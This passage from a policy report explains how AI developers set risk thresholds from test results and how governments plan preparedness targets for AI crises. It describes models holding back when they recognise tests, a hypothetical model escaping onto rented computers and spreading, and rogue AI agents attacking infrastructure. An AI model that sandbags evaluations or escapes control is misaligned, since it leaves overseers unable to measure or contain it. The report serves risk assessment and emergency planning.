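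Meta uses both kinds in sequence to assess the risk of cyberattacks. It starts with simple hacking puzzles, each with one target and few defences. It scores the model by *pass@10*, the chance that the model solves a puzzle at least once in ten tries. If the model scores below 75% in every category, Meta concludes that the risk is moderate or lower and stops there. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates the model as high risk and does not deploy it until harder tests have been run. Meta would confirm the rating if, for example, the model broke into a realistic company-sized network from start to finish, within ten tries, without setting off any standard alarm.

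A model can reach the 75% figure even if it fails on most tries. If every puzzle were equally hard and the ten tries were independent, it would need to solve a puzzle only 13% of the time on each try, since 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is about 0.75. Such a strict test suits a first screen, where missing a dangerous model is worse than running an unnecessary second test.

A model's failure on a test shows that it lacks an ability only to the extent that testers tried to make it succeed. Meta plans to test versions that do not refuse requests, give them suitable tools, and check the records for failures that an attacker could easily fix. But if a model can recognise tests and hold back during them, its failure no longer shows that it lacks the ability, so evaluators have to rule out holding back before relying on any other test.

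### How many successes are too many?

Suppose ten people without security training each try to cross the mock network with the model's help. Each has a 5% chance of success if the model is useless to them and a 30% chance if it is as useful as the experts in the water case feared. Evaluators can err either by raising a false alarm about a useless model or by missing a dangerous one.

| Successes that trigger action | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing the dangerous model |
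|---|---|---|
| 1 or more in 10 | 40% | 3% |
| 2 or more in 10 | 9% | 15% |
| 3 or more in 10 | 1% | 38% |
| 5 or more in 30 | 2% | 3% |

The original target for the water case, three successes in ten, would therefore miss the dangerous model more than a third of the time. Lowering the target to one success would catch nearly every dangerous model but would also flag many useless ones. Testing 30 people instead of ten makes both mistakes rare but costs three times as much. Evaluators should set the target before the test. Otherwise, a developer with a launch date to meet who sees two successes will find it easy to argue that the target was always three.

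Evaluators need something beyond the statistics, such as a judgement about the scenario or an estimate of harm, to explain why 30% is dangerous and 10% is not.

### Meta's levels

Meta defines its levels by how much a model contributes to a threat scenario. The current wording dates from April 2026.

| Level | Wording | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model "could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario associated with a catastrophic outcome" | Deploy |
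| High | Deployment "could substantially contribute to any threat scenario associated with a catastrophic outcome" | Deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Continued development could make such a contribution, or deployment "could uniquely enable the execution of at least one of the threat scenarios" and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned setting | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |

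A model reaches the high level if it contributes to any one scenario, even if it contributes nothing to the others, so adding a scenario to the set can only make the rating stricter. Weights don't affect the rating, though they may influence which tests Meta builds first.

Under Meta's 2026 version, more models should reach the thresholds, but fewer of them will have to stay unreleased. In the first version, from February 2025, the main standard was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, which is much harder to meet than contributing substantially. The first cyber scenario used to involve a fully patched company network with the best available security, and now involves one whose security is typical of its kind. But a high rating, which used to mean "Do not release", now means "Deploy with mitigations", and the consequence of a critical rating changed from "Stop" to "Develop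 with Mitigations".

Meta defines "substantially contribute" as being a material factor in the outcome. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, list "material" among the vague words that make developers' thresholds hard to enforce, along with "meaningful" and "significant", so Meta's definition replaces one vague word with another. Meta's tests are much clearer, and in practice they fix the level. An outsider could check whether a model broke into a network without triggering an alarm, but would struggle to check whether the model was a material factor in an outcome that has not happened.

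Some of the numbers in those tests have little visible connection to a scenario. For loss of control, Meta gives the example of scoring at least 40% on MASK, an honesty benchmark, without explaining why 40% is enough. For biological safeguards, its example is that a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% when testers use typical tricks to get round the safeguards. If each disguised question independently had a 40% chance of being refused or answered safely, an attacker who asked five would have a 99% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer (1 − 0.4⁵). Meta may require more of riskier models, but a scenario in which the attacker keeps trying would justify a much higher figure from the start.

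### Yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. They analyse each scenario by its deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that would enable the harm. They use this analysis to set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that marks an intolerable risk. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, while crossing the red line means suspending development or deployment.

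For the water case, evaluators might draw the yellow line where people using the model cross the mock network in one out of ten tries. The red line might require three out of ten, and also that criminals can get the model and water companies still connect their office networks to the ones that control their pumps. If the companies separated the two networks, the same score would no longer cross the red line. Including these conditions states an assumption that a pure capability threshold would leave implicit, but someone then has to keep checking how water companies build their networks.

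Having two lines also gives a developer time to build and test safeguards, because it can start once a model crosses the yellow line instead of waiting until a finished model has crossed the red one.

### Setting the level by estimated harm

Quantitative modellers start from an amount of harm and work back to a test result. Murray and colleagues, at SaferAI, use this equation for deliberate attacks:

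expected damage a year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

They separate the number of actors from the number of attempts because AI may attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and may also let existing attackers make more attempts by working faster.

Choosing the scenarios is the first of Murray and colleagues' six steps. In the second, they divide each scenario into parts that experts can estimate. Smaller parts are easier to match to a benchmark and make it clearer where AI helps. But experts may each imagine a different method for a small part, so their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could happen. They therefore stop dividing once an expert can estimate a part and the part covers all the ways AI might affect it.

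The third step is to calculate the baseline, which is the expected damage without AI. In a hypothetical case, 100 criminal groups each attempt two attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The baseline is then 100 × 2 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $10 million a year.

The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators. Murray and colleagues mostly use benchmarks, because studies with human participants are expensive and their results apply only to the model tested. They look for benchmarks that researchers respect, that resemble the steps of the attack, and on which the best models still score well below the maximum. They also rank the tasks by difficulty.

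In the fifth step, experts link the benchmark to the equation. They imagine a model that solves a given task more than nine times in ten but usually fails at anything harder. They then estimate each part of the equation for attackers with full access to that model, and repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. The table shows a shorter version for the invented case.

| Hardest task the model can solve | Groups | Attempts per group | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected damage a year |
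|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2 | 5% | $1 million | $10 million |
| Task 1 | 120 | 2.5 | 6% | $1.1 million | $19.8 million |
| Task 2 | 150 | 3 | 8% | $1.2 million | $43.2 million |
| Task 3 | 200 | 4 | 10% | $1.3 million | $104 million |

Suppose the limit on damage is $50 million a year. A model that can solve Task 2 but not Task 3 leads to $43.2 million, which is below the limit, while one that can solve Task 3 leads to far more than the limit. The evaluation target is therefore to test whether the model reliably solves Task 3, and to act if it does. No part of the equation more than doubles between no AI and a model that solves Task 3, but together the changes multiply the damage by more than ten.

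Small errors multiply in the same way. If each of the four estimates for Task 2 were only 4% too low, the true figure would be $50.5 million, over the limit. Experts cannot estimate the number of criminal groups to within 4%, so an estimate of $43.2 million is weak evidence that damage would stay below $50 million. This is why the sixth step, Murray and colleagues' simulation, produces a range of possible totals instead of a single figure. A developer could then use a rule such as "act if there is more than a 10% chance that damage exceeds $50 million". Under that rule, the developer would very likely act at Task 2.

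The limit has to come from outside the model. Murray and colleagues suggest setting one for a whole category of risk and then working out each scenario's share. If this scenario represented a tenth of all cyber risk, a $500 million limit for the category would give the scenario a limit of $50 million. They cite American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent figure for AI, and Jackson and colleagues think that society has to define intolerable risk and that better statistics can't do so.

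### What the nine cyber models found

SaferAI has applied the method to the nine cyberattack scenarios it selected. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. The model of this scenario has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

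The indicators were two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. When the team ran its calculations in October 2025, the best models solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, scores that newer models have surpassed.

With AI at that level, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and rose most for email fraud by amateurs. Damage was higher again for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. None of the four parts of the equation was the main cause of the increase across all the scenarios, so an evaluator who tested only whether a model makes attacks more likely to succeed would miss much of the estimated effect.

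In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, estimated damage fell. The imaginary experts thought that AI tools of the time would mislead or hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For many estimates, they calculate the mean as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. A baseline with a best guess of 10 and a range of 5 to 60 has a mean of 17.5. If the estimate with AI has the same best guess but a range of 8 to 12, its mean is 10. The damage appears to fall by 43%, although the best guess hasn't changed. The imaginary experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so some of the apparent benefit to defenders is probably not real.

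The one scenario that both groups estimated shows how much the choice of experts matters. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When multiplied together, the humans' estimates implied a much larger rise in total risk than the language model's, in places more than ten times as large. In the invented case, a tenfold difference would move a model from well under the limit to well over it. The other eight scenarios, which only the language model estimated, may therefore understate the risk.

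The indicators also fit some scenarios badly. Email fraud had the largest increase, yet neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people. The estimate assumes that a model good at hacking tasks will also be good at writing persuasive messages. An evaluator could therefore build a test of deception, which would be more useful than another hacking benchmark.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and consider the results more useful for comparing which risks or attack steps deserve attention first. For example, they found that AI tended to help most with getting into a system, running malicious code and causing the final damage. They assumed that attackers could use the AI without restrictions and that defenders did not respond with new measures, both of which tend to raise the estimates.

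### Updating the estimate as evidence arrives

Jackson and colleagues criticise yes-or-no thresholds, under which a model just below the line counts as safe and one just above it as dangerous, even if the test cannot tell them apart. They propose *Bayesian networks*, which are diagrams of connected variables where changing the probability of one alters the probabilities of the others. The variables can include factors that tests of the model don't measure, such as how often filters detect a fraudulent email and how quickly defenders adapt.

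As a hypothetical example of how this could set a threshold, suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a new model writes fraudulent emails as well as a professional criminal. If it does, there is a 40% chance that losses from such emails double within a year. If not, the chance is 10%. The overall chance of doubling is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 19%, which is below the 25% at which the developer has agreed to act.

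The evaluators then run an experiment in which the model's emails fool as many volunteers as a professional's do. They believe this would happen 80% of the time if the model were that good and 20% of the time if it were not. The chance that it is that good rises to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, and the chance of doubled losses rises to 29%, so the developer has to act. If email companies later introduced better filters that cut the 40% to 20%, the chance of doubled losses would fall to 16%, and the developer could relax its safeguards without retesting the model.

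SaferAI's team also uses a Bayesian network, but mainly to multiply the steps of an attack and combine the experts' uncertainty. Murray and colleagues note that their network cannot answer every question of this type, such as how likely one step is to succeed given that another has. Jackson and colleagues want a network that people update continually and can also use to infer causes from outcomes. In the example, if losses doubled after the experiment and before the new filters, there would be an 87% chance that the model was as good as a professional.

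SaferAI, however, has produced results, while Jackson and colleagues present a plan and an illustration but no finished threshold. They acknowledge that there may be too little data to fill a large network, that security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports to sell products, and that a network will go out of date if nobody maintains it. The method also still needs a cut-off, and the developer in the example would have to explain where the 25% came from. But the cut-off applies to the probability of a harmful outcome instead of a test score, and people outside the company can discuss that probability more easily.

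### Capability is only a source of risk

Murray and colleagues, like Touzet and colleagues, object to treating a capability as if it were the risk. This criticism applies to most of the tests above, and a capability threshold can mislead in at least three ways.

Testing each step of an attack separately can miss the combined effect. Suppose a developer would act if a model made an attack on a water system six times as likely to succeed. The model doubles the chances of getting in, moving through the system undetected and disabling the pumps. Each result is below the developer's threshold, but together they make the attack eight times as likely to succeed. Testing the whole attack, or combining the three results in the risk model, would reveal this.

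An evaluation target can also ignore how the developer releases the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies AI-enabled harm by a number that depends on access. The multiplier is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's public service, less than 1 if only approved customers can, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. In the invented case, a model that solves Task 2 adds $33.2 million of harm to the $10 million baseline. With the same test score, the total is about $20 million if the model is limited to approved customers (a multiplier of 0.3) and about $60 million, which is over the limit, if it is downloadable (a multiplier of 1.5).

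Finally, changes in the world can alter expected damage even if the model stays the same. If police action halved the number of criminal groups, expected damage at Task 2 would fall to $21.6 million. If a rise in ransom payments doubled the damage per success, it would rise to $86.4 million. A threshold that was reasonable when the developer set it could be far too strict or too lax a year later.

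There are still good reasons to use capability thresholds. A developer can test a model in days but has no direct way to count criminal groups. Outsiders can check a test result by repeating the test, which they cannot do with an expert's guess. A company under commercial pressure could also choose an optimistic estimate of how many people would misuse its product. Murray and colleagues' warning about their own figures shows that estimates of harm are not yet reliable enough to base a release decision on.

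Estimates of harm can help set capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues use them this way and leave the release decision to a separate process. A developer that did this would publish the test result that triggers action along with the assumptions behind it, such as 150 groups, three attempts each and release through a public service. If an assumption stopped being true, the developer would recalculate the threshold, even if no new model had appeared.

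### How far developers' thresholds diverge

Developers with similar worries about cyberattacks set quite different thresholds. Anterola and colleagues compared three companies' thresholds in July 2026, and Jackson and colleagues compared those of a larger group in January. The table applies some of the thresholds they collected, and Meta's newer one, to the water case. The hypothetical model in this case raises the chance of an undetected move from 5% to 30% but does not help with the other steps or find new software flaws.

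| Developer and level | What crosses the threshold | Would this model cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, high | A substantial contribution to an attack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | Probably |
| Microsoft, high | Meaningful help for people with low or medium skill in carrying out highly disruptive attacks, including on infrastructure | Probably |
| OpenAI, high | Removing bottlenecks that stop attackers from scaling up, for example by automating whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets | Debatable |
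| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Only if $250 million a year is severe |
| Amazon, critical | Enabling a moderately skilled person to find valuable new software flaws and automate their use | No |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in its February 2026 policy | Not applicable |

Anthropic's earlier policy described the cyber danger but said that the exact threshold was not yet clear. The new version dropped the category, so the policy sets no cyber result that commits the company to act. Anthropic still evaluates its models for cyber risks, and Jackson and colleagues note that a separate compliance document from the company sets out levels of cyber risk.

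Some of the disagreement arises because the companies measure different things. OpenAI's threshold concerns what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's concerns how much harm it adds compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues think the two thresholds describe roughly the same danger, but that a model could cross OpenAI's without crossing Google DeepMind's. OpenAI also has a critical level for models that can attack well-defended systems in new ways with almost no human help. The other two companies have no equivalent.

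A few developers have set numerical thresholds. Jackson and colleagues found that Magic, a small AI company, set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. An early OpenAI framework proposed a twofold time saving on important hacking tasks, but the company later removed it. These figures are easier to check than "meaningful", but an outsider can't infer from either one how much damage would follow.

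Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard, defined by expected harm, and any company could adopt a stricter one. They argue that when one company's threshold is weak or can't be checked, its competitors face pressure to match it. But companies would also have to agree on the baseline level of harm. One estimate puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. A limit of "1% more harm" would allow an extra $5 billion a year using the $500 billion estimate, but $166 million using the FBI figure.

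For cyberattacks, they could at least build an illustrative model, though they had to assume most of the values. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to justify any number. Until that changes, developers will probably have to keep setting thresholds by expert judgement about particular scenarios, as Meta does, and running studies that compare people with and without access to the model, as Gupta and colleagues did.

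## Deriving preparedness targets for governments

Developers can use test results to decide when to add safeguards, but governments also have to be able to act if those safeguards fail. For about twenty years, governments have worked back from scenarios to list what they must be able to do, and the methods proposed for AI build on that experience.

### From an anthrax attack to 47 dispensing sites

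In the mid-2000s, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios. Most were about terrorism, and the rest covered hazards such as a major earthquake and pandemic influenza. Planners then listed nearly 4,800 tasks that people might have to perform in such events and used the critical ones to define 37 capabilities. DHS's *Target Capabilities List* (2007) gives measures and suggested quantities for these capabilities. The table follows one capability through this process.

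| Step | Result for the anthrax scenario |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Anthrax spreads through the air of one metropolitan area, and 2 million people may have breathed it in |
| Tasks | Open dispensing sites, send people with symptoms to hospital, give everyone else the right drug and dose |
| Capability | "Mass prophylaxis", or giving people medicine before they fall ill |
| Target | Everyone at risk gets a first course within 48 hours, from 47 sites (one for every 42,554 people) |

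The 47 sites can together serve 47,667 people an hour, or about 1,014 each. At that rate they need 42 hours to reach 2 million people, which leaves six hours to set up. Other measures in the list fit this timetable, since the first staff must be in place within three hours and the equipment within four. But DHS assumed that every site would work at full capacity throughout. At 80% of capacity, the same sites would miss 400,000 people, and the city would need 59 sites to reach everyone in the same time.

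Stakeholder working groups suggested the quantities, and DHS told them not to let their knowledge of current resources limit their thinking, so the results are "ideal states of preparedness", not requirements. For each capability, the groups could study in depth one scenario that made heavy demands on it. For hospital beds they used pandemic influenza, with 733,000 people in hospital on a given day, and set a target of 500 extra beds per million people. The US had about 300 million people at the time, so the target came to about 150,000 extra beds, enough for about a fifth of the patients, and existing beds would have had to take the rest.

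Sizing a capability for its most demanding scenario gives planners a definite number, but that number depends on details specific to the scenario. A thousand people an hour can safely visit the same dispensing site after an anthrax attack because anthrax does not spread from person to person, whereas plague, another of the 15 scenarios, can spread among people waiting in line. DHS acknowledged that its analysis of dispensing sites reflected only the anthrax scenario.

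### A sentence with blanks to fill in

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is part of DHS, later asked states and communities to set their own targets. Officials replaced the 37 target capabilities with a new list of "core capabilities", and the *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* assigns each target capability to exactly one core capability. Communities now use the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA) to identify the threats they face and then set a target for each core capability. According to FEMA (2020), the third edition of its guide introduced standard wording for the impacts and targets.

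The standard wording works like a sentence with blanks. The State of Oregon's *2025 State Capability Assessment* (2025) fills in the blanks for a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the coast:

- Public information: within 6 hours, deliver reliable information to 2,548,000 people, including 66,400 with limited English.
- Coordination: within 6 hours, set up a unified command across 45 jurisdictions and 33 partner organisations, and maintain it for 18 months.
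- Planning: every 2 years, update all the emergency plans that define the partners' roles.

Each target includes an action, a quantity and a time, so an auditor can check most of it. Oregon then asks its agencies whether they have gaps in planning, organisation, equipment, training or exercises, to help find out why it would miss a target. Unlike the others, the target for identifying threats has no scenario attached. It commits the state to reassessing its threats with the same jurisdictions and partners every three years.

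According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), Britain's central National Capabilities Assessment measures how well prepared the government is for the "reasonable worst case" of each major risk, meaning its worst plausible version. The 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities and was the first with a dedicated red team to look for flaws. The assessment is internal, so outsiders can't see which capabilities fell short. A parallel review of local emergency planning has covered cyber incidents and the loss of water supplies.

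The reasonable worst case creates the same problem as the anthrax scenario. Since COVID-19, planners have widened the pandemic worst case beyond influenza to cover all five routes of transmission. The Cabinet Office is reviewing its method and considering several scenarios for each risk, with changes planned from 2027.

### Rating capabilities against AI scenarios

Whereas DHS and FEMA use a scenario mainly to decide how much of a capability to hold, Mengesha and colleagues use a set of scenarios to decide which capabilities to build first. They start with a list of 65 capabilities, each a function applied to a target. "Contain" applied to "compute", for example, could mean making cloud companies cut off the computers running a dangerous AI system. The functions come mostly from the stages of incident response. Four of the targets come from an earlier study of AI governance, and the team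 added seven that a government might have to act on in an emergency.

The team puts the capabilities and the scenarios in a grid, or matrix, and rates each capability in each scenario on five criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Possible ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Does the scenario create a need for this? | Yes or no; if no, the other ratings stay blank |
| Deployable (D) | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
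| Necessary (N) | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness (E) | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 negligible, 2 partial, 3 major |
| Side effects (X) | How much harm would the action itself do? | 1 money and effort only, 2 significant, 3 severe |

Side effects count as severe if they last for years or fall on people who faced little of the original danger. The team rates effectiveness and side effects separately because a single score would hide the trade-off between them. For example, shutting down every data centre in a country might stop a rogue AI system but also leave hospitals unable to function.

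Ratings also depend on when the government acts, so raters divide the scenario into moments and start with the earliest. At each one, they ask whether the need exists yet, whether a government acting in good faith would know about it and agree to act, and whether the action could reach its target. They rate the capability at the first moment when all three answers are yes. They assume that capabilities that would normally come earlier, such as the government's own detection, are missing and that later ones are in place.

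Suppose a model escapes onto computers at one rented site, and the number of sites doubles every 12 hours. After 24 hours there are four sites, and the developer notices and reports the escape. The need existed from the start, but the government only learns of it now. Cutting off all four sites would end the crisis, so effectiveness is 3. Other customers at those sites would lose service, so side effects are 2. Nothing else would work, so the capability is necessary.

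To judge whether the government could improvise, raters look for the last moment before delay makes the action less effective or more harmful. If officials can get at most 16 sites cut off at once, that moment is 48 hours after the escape. A rater would probably conclude that a government with no preparation could not find a legal power, assemble a team and reach 16 companies, some of them perhaps abroad, in the one day it would have.

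The table fills in the row for this capability with invented scenarios and ratings, because Mengesha and colleagues do not publish a completed row. Severity (S) is 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for an existential one.

| Scenario | S | A | D | N | E | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model escapes onto rented computers | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Criminals use a public model to stop a city's water | 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 3 |
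| AI security agents mistake one another for intruders | 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 1 |
| Officers use a secret model to seize power | 2 | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| An engineered virus spreads | 2 | No | – | – | – | – |

In the water case, cutting off the computers that run the public model would come after the pumps had stopped, and millions of other users would lose the model. In the seizure of power, the plotters and the country's defences might depend on the same computers.

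### Five rules for choosing priorities

Each decision rule scores a capability by the share of scenarios in which the capability meets the rule's condition. The table applies five rules to the capability above and to a second one, a lead agency that calls in other agencies when a crisis starts. Suppose the lead agency is partly effective in all five scenarios, is necessary in three of them, including the escaped-model scenario, and requires only money and effort.

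| Rule | What it counts | Condition | Cutting off computers | Lead agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Helps without backfiring | A, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | 2/5 | 5/5 |
| Decisive-only | Changes the course of the crisis | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | 1/5 | 0/5 |
| Do-no-harm | Helps at the cost of money and effort only | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | 1/5 | 5/5 |
| Load-bearing | Helps and has no substitute | N, E ≥ 2 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
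| Worst-case | The same, in existential scenarios only | N, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The agency comes first under three rules, ties under one, and comes last under the decisive-only rule. A government that mainly wanted to help in as many crises as possible would fund the agency, while one that wanted to be able to end a crisis would fund the power to cut off computers.

The worst-case scores look low because only one of the five scenarios is existential, so 1/5 is the highest possible score. Mengesha and colleagues also define a version of the worst-case rule that includes global catastrophes, under which cutting off computers would score 2/5. They call the load-bearing rule "minimax" in one place, although, unlike the usual minimax rule, it does not compare worst outcomes.

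None of the five conditions covers whether a government could improvise the capability, so two capabilities with the same score could need very different amounts of preparation. Planners could account for this by ranking the capabilities first and then giving budget priority to those that nobody could improvise. Otherwise they might spend years preparing something that they could have arranged quickly when needed.

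### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of their 65 capabilities. Four of the five authors did the rating, and each capability received at most two ratings. The team describes the results as illustrative.

Two kinds of coordination, mobilising institutions and joint action with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule. Coordination helps in most crises but rarely ends them, and under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions met the condition in only one of the 28 scenarios. Containing a deployed AI system met it in nine, more than any other capability.

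The choice of rule probably matters more than the pilot indicates. The paper suggests that if most rules really do give the same ranking, a government could act before deciding which rule it prefers. That would be useful, but some agreement is inevitable because the rules overlap so much. Every scenario that counts under do-no-harm or decisive-only also counts under no-regret, and every one that counts under worst-case also counts under load-bearing. Four of the five rules also accept partial effectiveness, and the one that requires major effectiveness produced a different ranking.

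The authors also looked for capabilities needed only in existential scenarios by removing those also needed in global catastrophes. This left four forms of containment, applied to compute, models, deployment and infrastructure, which they present as insurance against the worst cases. But containing a deployed system was decisive in nine scenarios, and only seven were existential, so it must also have been decisive in at least two non-existential ones.

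Loss of control was the most demanding, with some scenarios needing 12 of the 13 capabilities at once and no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 independently had a 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). For a 90% chance overall, each would have to work more than 99% of the time.

This dependence is a problem for any ranked list. A government that built the top six capabilities and then ran out of money would be partly prepared for many scenarios, but might be unable to manage any of the most demanding loss-of-control scenarios. It could instead choose one of those scenarios and build every capability that scenario needs. By contrast, the power-concentration scenario "Winning the AGI Race" needed none of the 13 capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues think either their list has a gap or the problem is not one for emergency response.

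They also compared how often each class of scenario required a capability with how often a government could have improvised it. The gap was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. The last two gaps may be smaller because health agencies and cyber response teams already exist, whereas few institutions have had to contain an AI system.

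Small differences between these figures mean little. With 13 capabilities and at most eight scenarios, each class has at most 104 combinations, so changing one judgement moves the gap between classes by roughly a percentage point. Two or three changed judgements could reverse the order of biological and cyber scenarios. Closing the gap between loss of control and biological attacks would take about 25. That gap is probably not due to chance, though four raters who share an outlook could still have produced it. The authors say that ratings of what a government could improvise are informed guesses where no government has ever acted.

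A pilot of this size is most useful for finding questions to investigate. It gives a government reason to check whether containment depends on many parts at once, or whether its cyber agencies could take on loss-of-control work that hasn't been assigned to anyone. It is too small to show that one capability deserves more money than another. A larger panel would reduce the effect of random disagreement between raters, but it would not correct for any capabilities missing from the list.

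### From a priority to a target

Even a complete matrix would show only which capabilities matter, not how much of each to hold, how fast it must work or when to start paying for it. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method produces an order of priority, not a budget. To set preparedness targets, planners can return to the DHS approach and use a demanding scenario to size each chosen capability.

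In the example of the escaped model, the government learns of the escape 24 hours after it happens and has to act within 48 hours of it. A target in FEMA's style might be: "Within 24 hours of a developer's report, the lead agency can get up to 16 computing sites cut off, and has shown this in an exercise in the past year."

The target depends heavily on how fast the copies spread. If the number of sites doubled every six hours instead of every 12, there would already be 16 when the developer made its report, and the agency would have no time. A faster team couldn't solve that problem, so the government would have to either shorten the first 24 hours, for example by requiring developers to monitor for escapes and report them at once, or arrange to cut off many more sites.

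The first 24 hours are also when a government has least control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks. It adds that models may behave differently in tests, and that people can modify open models with little oversight. It also found no agreed threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. The target's clock starts with a developer's report, so the government would need to define what developers have to report.

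Coordination targets are cheaper and easier to check. Mengesha and colleagues suggest appointing a lead institution in advance for each class of crisis, and checking which contacts officials already have at AI developers, equipment suppliers and allied regulators. They note, citing Chatham House research, that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 rather than before them. The corresponding targets could be to publish a list of lead institutions and to make a test call to every contact twice a year.

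Each target also needs someone responsible for meeting it, because a target without an owner is unlikely to receive a budget. DHS suggested which level of government should lead on each element of a capability, with states and localities leading on dispensing sites. In Britain, the Cabinet Office led the 2026 assessment, but Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out which AI capabilities departments need.

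The right target also varies by country. The ratings assume a generally competent government, but a country that hosts large data centres can cut them off more easily than one whose companies rent computers abroad. The target for a country that relies on computers abroad might be a tested agreement with the host country.

### One crisis in a room

RAND has approached the same question differently, through "Day After" exercises in which officials and experts spend two hours responding to a single AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". Each run had 11 to 14 participants, who played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the group of senior officials that advises the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

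In the first turn, a cyberattack disrupts vehicles, drones, water and power across the United States and leaves 26 people dead in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have spread through computer systems worldwide. After each run, analysts reviewed the notes to identify the judgements that decisions had depended on, the capabilities participants wanted and the plans they thought someone should have written.

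The main finding was that the response depended heavily on identifying the attacker. Participants wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan if it was behind the attack, but wanted its immediate help to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI system, and they could hardly do both. They therefore asked for a way to analyse AI systems quickly and trace an attack to its source. They also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, a response plan written in advance, and the ability to shut down particular machines without shutting down all of them.

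Participants had doubts about some of these requests. They were unsure whether a coordinated shutdown was feasible, because many companies, including some abroad, would have to cooperate. Some thought that shutdown switches would have to be physical, because an attacker who controlled a machine could disable a software switch. They also noted that most people who understand advanced AI work for private companies, so rapid analysis might need a partnership with AI developers.

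RAND has since run exercises on other crises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report with the same main title, covers an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

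| | Robot Insurgency | Viral Uplift | European exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Rogue AI agents attack infrastructure | An AI-designed virus causes a pandemic while others race to make similar weapons | Criminals exploit a government-backed model, then a similar open model with few safeguards appears |
| Runs | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Participants | 50 | 119 | 15–20 in each |
| Prominent requests | Rapid analysis and attribution, targeted shutdown, resilient infrastructure | Biological surveillance and early warning, monitoring of proliferation, intelligence | Agreed thresholds for a crisis, reviews of cyber defences, independent testing of models |

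The European officials had no agreed definition of a national crisis, so they lost time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Shamir and colleagues also found that officials could not assess the risk confidently because they had to rely on the developer's account of its own model. In the second turn, the open model removed the leverage the officials had held over a single company.

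Somani and colleagues also found that the threshold was missing when they studied policies. The agreement is encouraging, but two researchers worked on both studies, so the evidence is not fully independent.

### Depth or spread

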